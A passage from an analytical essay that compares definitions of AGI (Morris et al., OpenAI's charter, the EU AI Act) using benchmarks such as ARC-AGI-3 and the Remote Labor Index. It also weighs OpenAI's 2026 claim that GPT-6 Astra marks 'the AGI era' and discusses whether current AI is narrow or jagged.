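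Under the Act, the general-purpose category determines which companies have duties such as documenting how they trained a model, and it does not depend on comparing models with people. Its threshold is therefore much lower than that of any definition of AGI, and its boundary is sometimes different. For example, a large image generator can count as general-purpose under the guidelines, whereas Morris and colleagues classed the image generator DALL-E 2 as narrow. The Act also does not require a check before a company releases a model, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. A company takes on no extra duties by announcing that it has achieved AGI.

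### Four cases

Applying the five criteria to the same four cases shows where the criteria conflict. The first two cases are Stockfish, a chess engine, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The other two use the same leading language model, once answering a prompt by itself and once working as an agent, which means that other software runs it repeatedly, lets it use tools and saves its notes. Morris and colleagues themselves rated Stockfish and AlphaFold, and most of the other verdicts come from applying each definition as worded.

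| Criterion | Stockfish | AlphaFold | Language model alone | Same model as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range and level | Narrow, superhuman | Narrow, superhuman | General, at least emerging | General, and stronger on many tasks |
| Learning efficiency | Very low | Very low | Some, from examples in the prompt | High in short, unfamiliar games |
| Mental abilities | Close to 0% | Close to 0% | Partial (57% for GPT-5 in 2025) | Depends on whether tools count |
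| Economic output | Not AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI, because it does not act by itself | Not AGI on current tests of paid work |
| EU AI Act | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose | General-purpose model | General-purpose system built on such a model |

The specialised programs are narrow by all five criteria. AlphaFold generalises in one sense, since it can predict the shape of a protein that nobody has studied. But it cannot learn a different kind of task, and though it is very valuable to biologists, it does only a small part of their work.

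The verdicts differ most for the agent, partly because of a disagreement about tools. Suppose a student discusses a lecture with a language model on Monday and asks about it again on Friday. The model alone has no record of Monday's conversation, but an agent can look it up in its saved notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that feeding a model huge amounts of text hides its lack of long-term memory, and that letting it search the web hides its unreliable recall. They say feeding it so much text is expensive and breaks down when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

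Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how a system works inside, and testing the model alone would reveal little about what people actually use. They admit it is awkward that a model's intelligence then depends on the software around it. By the same reasoning, a person would become more intelligent when given a calculator.

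Nilsson would have sided with Burnell and colleagues, because he thought general competence lay partly in using tools well. Their approach is also better for predicting what a system will do at work. Testing the model alone is more useful for finding out what happens when no suitable tool exists or the notes are wrong.

Autonomy is another reason for the different verdicts. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, so a model that only answers questions cannot qualify, however good its answers are. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate choice about how a system is used. Under their scheme, a hospital could use a very capable system only to check a doctor's prescriptions without making the system any less general.

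### ARC-AGI-3

Striking recent evidence comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's tests of learning efficiency. In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that its own small studio invented. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do, what the objects are and what counts as winning.

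The foundation judges players by how many moves they make, regardless of how long they think, which penalises a program that finds the solution by trying everything. If a typical person finishes a level in 40 moves and a program takes 400, the program has solved the puzzle but learned much less efficiently. To set the human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. People can solve all the games, most of them within a few minutes.

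| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the May score, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores. ARC Prize's public results also list GPT-6.2's perfect score, 99.09 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

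In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward from one move to the next. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses it when it gets too long.

OpenAI had complained about this before Astra's release. Bigio and Sanders, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, argued that generic test software discards a model's reasoning, which OpenAI's own products keep. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* took the other side and stressed that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the benchmark's own software. Comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6's 7.8 per cent is misleading, since much of the difference comes from the setup. But even on the standard setup, the score rose eightfold in about two months.

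The standard setup is fairer for comparing models with each other because every model gets the same software, but the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing them with people, since people do not lose their train of thought between moves. Astra's results support this, because they suggest that the standard score depends a good deal on something other than puzzle-solving ability, perhaps on how well the model writes notes. On the standard setup, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with its reasoning turned off and only 17.5 per cent with a little reasoning, while on the adapted setup it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level.

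With the adapted setup, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but it wrote that Astra had now surpassed people by this measure. Astra wrote itself notes in a compact code it invented, recording where the objects were and which moves to make next.

### Tests on paid work

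Most jobs are very different from a game with fixed rules and a definite end. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses real freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, says the test has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them, or about 25 hours per project. Human judges compare each AI system's work with the professional's, and the system's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

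In October 2025 the best system scored 2.5 per cent. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, or about 38 of the 240 projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the figure as 16.1 per cent. Fable 5 could work on each project for up to 24 hours, with a full desktop computer and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised its work before it finished. Better models have come out since July, so the score probably understates what the best systems can do now.

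The failures can be hard to spot. One project required pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was a crude, untextured block. An automated judge that did not open the 3D file would have missed this. When the Center for AI Safety tried such a judge, it accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25 per cent.

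OpenAI's own test, GDPval, gives much higher scores. It covers tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9 per cent of comparisons, while the same model scored 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests use realistic tasks from paid work, so the gap shows how much scores depend on the choice of tasks. Many GDPval tasks involve documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which suit language models, whereas the freelance projects often require hours of work in specialist software.

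Neither test covers a whole job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that the tasks in both are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply full automation. For example, a test supplies the floor plan and the measurements, but a working architect may first have to discover that the floor plan is out of date and then persuade the client to pay for a new survey.

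### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The headline of Fried (2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, who closed a press briefing with those words. Brockman's full statement was more cautious. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a report reproduced in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

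A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did in the company's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. That fairly describes the briefing, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI has achieved AGI.

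The best argument for the claim is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3. Chollet designed these tests to defeat systems that rely on memory and practice, and Astra learned the unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person. Astra can also do a lot of ordinary office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model filling in forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data and installing and testing software. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Nobody wrote a separate program for each of these jobs, and in 2005 most researchers would probably have called a machine that could do them all generally intelligent.

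ARC Prize had good reason to exaggerate the importance of its own test, but although it called Astra a major milestone, it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that specialists in Australia also disputed OpenAI's claim.

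Tests of paid work strengthen the same objection. In July 2026 the best system on the Remote Labor Index, a different model from Astra, still fell short of the professionals on about five projects in six. Astra may do better, but it would have to do much better to meet OpenAI's own definition of AGI. Economically valuable work also includes physical jobs such as nursing, building and cooking, which Astra cannot do without a body.

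Brockman could reply that people have always disagreed about the definition of AGI, and that Astra qualifies under some serious definitions. Legg, for example, described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, which leaves out physical work. The reply has some force, but it requires replacing the charter's definition with one that is easier to meet. A company can reasonably do that if it says so, but "the AGI era" is too vague to show which definition applies.

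### Is most AI still narrow?

How much of today's AI is narrow depends on whether one counts programs or what people do with them. An ordinary phone may have a chatbot and four narrow programs that recognise its owner's face, filter spam, sort photographs and correct spelling. Banks, factories and shops use many more narrow programs to detect fraud, inspect parts and recommend products, and most of these need to be fast and cheap to run, not versatile. By number of programs, most deployed AI is therefore probably still narrow, although this judgement is based on familiar examples, not a count.

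The description is out of date when judged by range of use. The chatbot on the phone can draft a letter, explain a rash and plan a holiday, and its owner may use it for far more kinds of task than the other four programs combined. The research and investment that once went into separate programs for translation, summarising and question answering now go largely into general models.

Companies also use general models for narrow jobs. A bank may instruct one to answer questions about lost cards and refuse everything else. Customers see a narrow product, but the model is still general, so the bank can extend the product to mortgages by changing the instructions. In the 1980s, the bank would have needed a new expert system for mortgages. Nilsson complained about programs that could do only one thing, so his complaint does not apply to a general model limited by its instructions.

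### Uneven ability

Researchers often call current AI "jagged", meaning that it is excellent at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others that seem no harder. On the Remote Labor Index, models finish in minutes some digital art or programming work that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music or test a video game by playing it. How long a project took a professional does not predict whether an AI system will succeed at it. One could treat such systems as a third category, neither narrow nor general.

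The *ARC-AGI-3* paper rejects the label "jagged". It argues that models do well wherever they have plenty of knowledge of a subject and software can check their answers exactly during training, as in programming, and that they remain tied to the tasks their developers trained them on. The freelance results fit this only partly, because models also do well at making pictures, and software cannot check whether a picture is good. The paper also dates from before Astra learned the foundation's own games.

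People's abilities are also uneven. A good lawyer may be hopeless at drawing, and nobody concludes that lawyers lack general intelligence. But in people, abilities tend to go together. An employer who reads a well-argued report can guess that its writer will manage a simple calendar, but that guess is much less reliable if the writer is an AI system.

Two systems with the same average score can also differ in how many jobs they can do, because one may be more uneven than the other. Suppose each job needs three abilities, chosen at random from ten, and two systems both average 60 per cent. The first scores 60 on every ability, so it can do every job that requires a score of 50 on each ability it needs, and none that requires 70. The second scores 100 on six abilities and 0 on the other four. It can do jobs at either level, but only if all three abilities are among those six. This is true of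 20 of the 120 possible combinations, or one job in six.

Most current systems are more like the second than the first, which helps explain how the same model can look superhuman in a demonstration and disappoint an employer. But jagged systems do not require a third category, because there is no clear point at which a system that gains abilities stops being jagged and becomes general. With a seventh ability, the second system could do 35 of the 120 jobs instead of 20, and with nine it could do 84.
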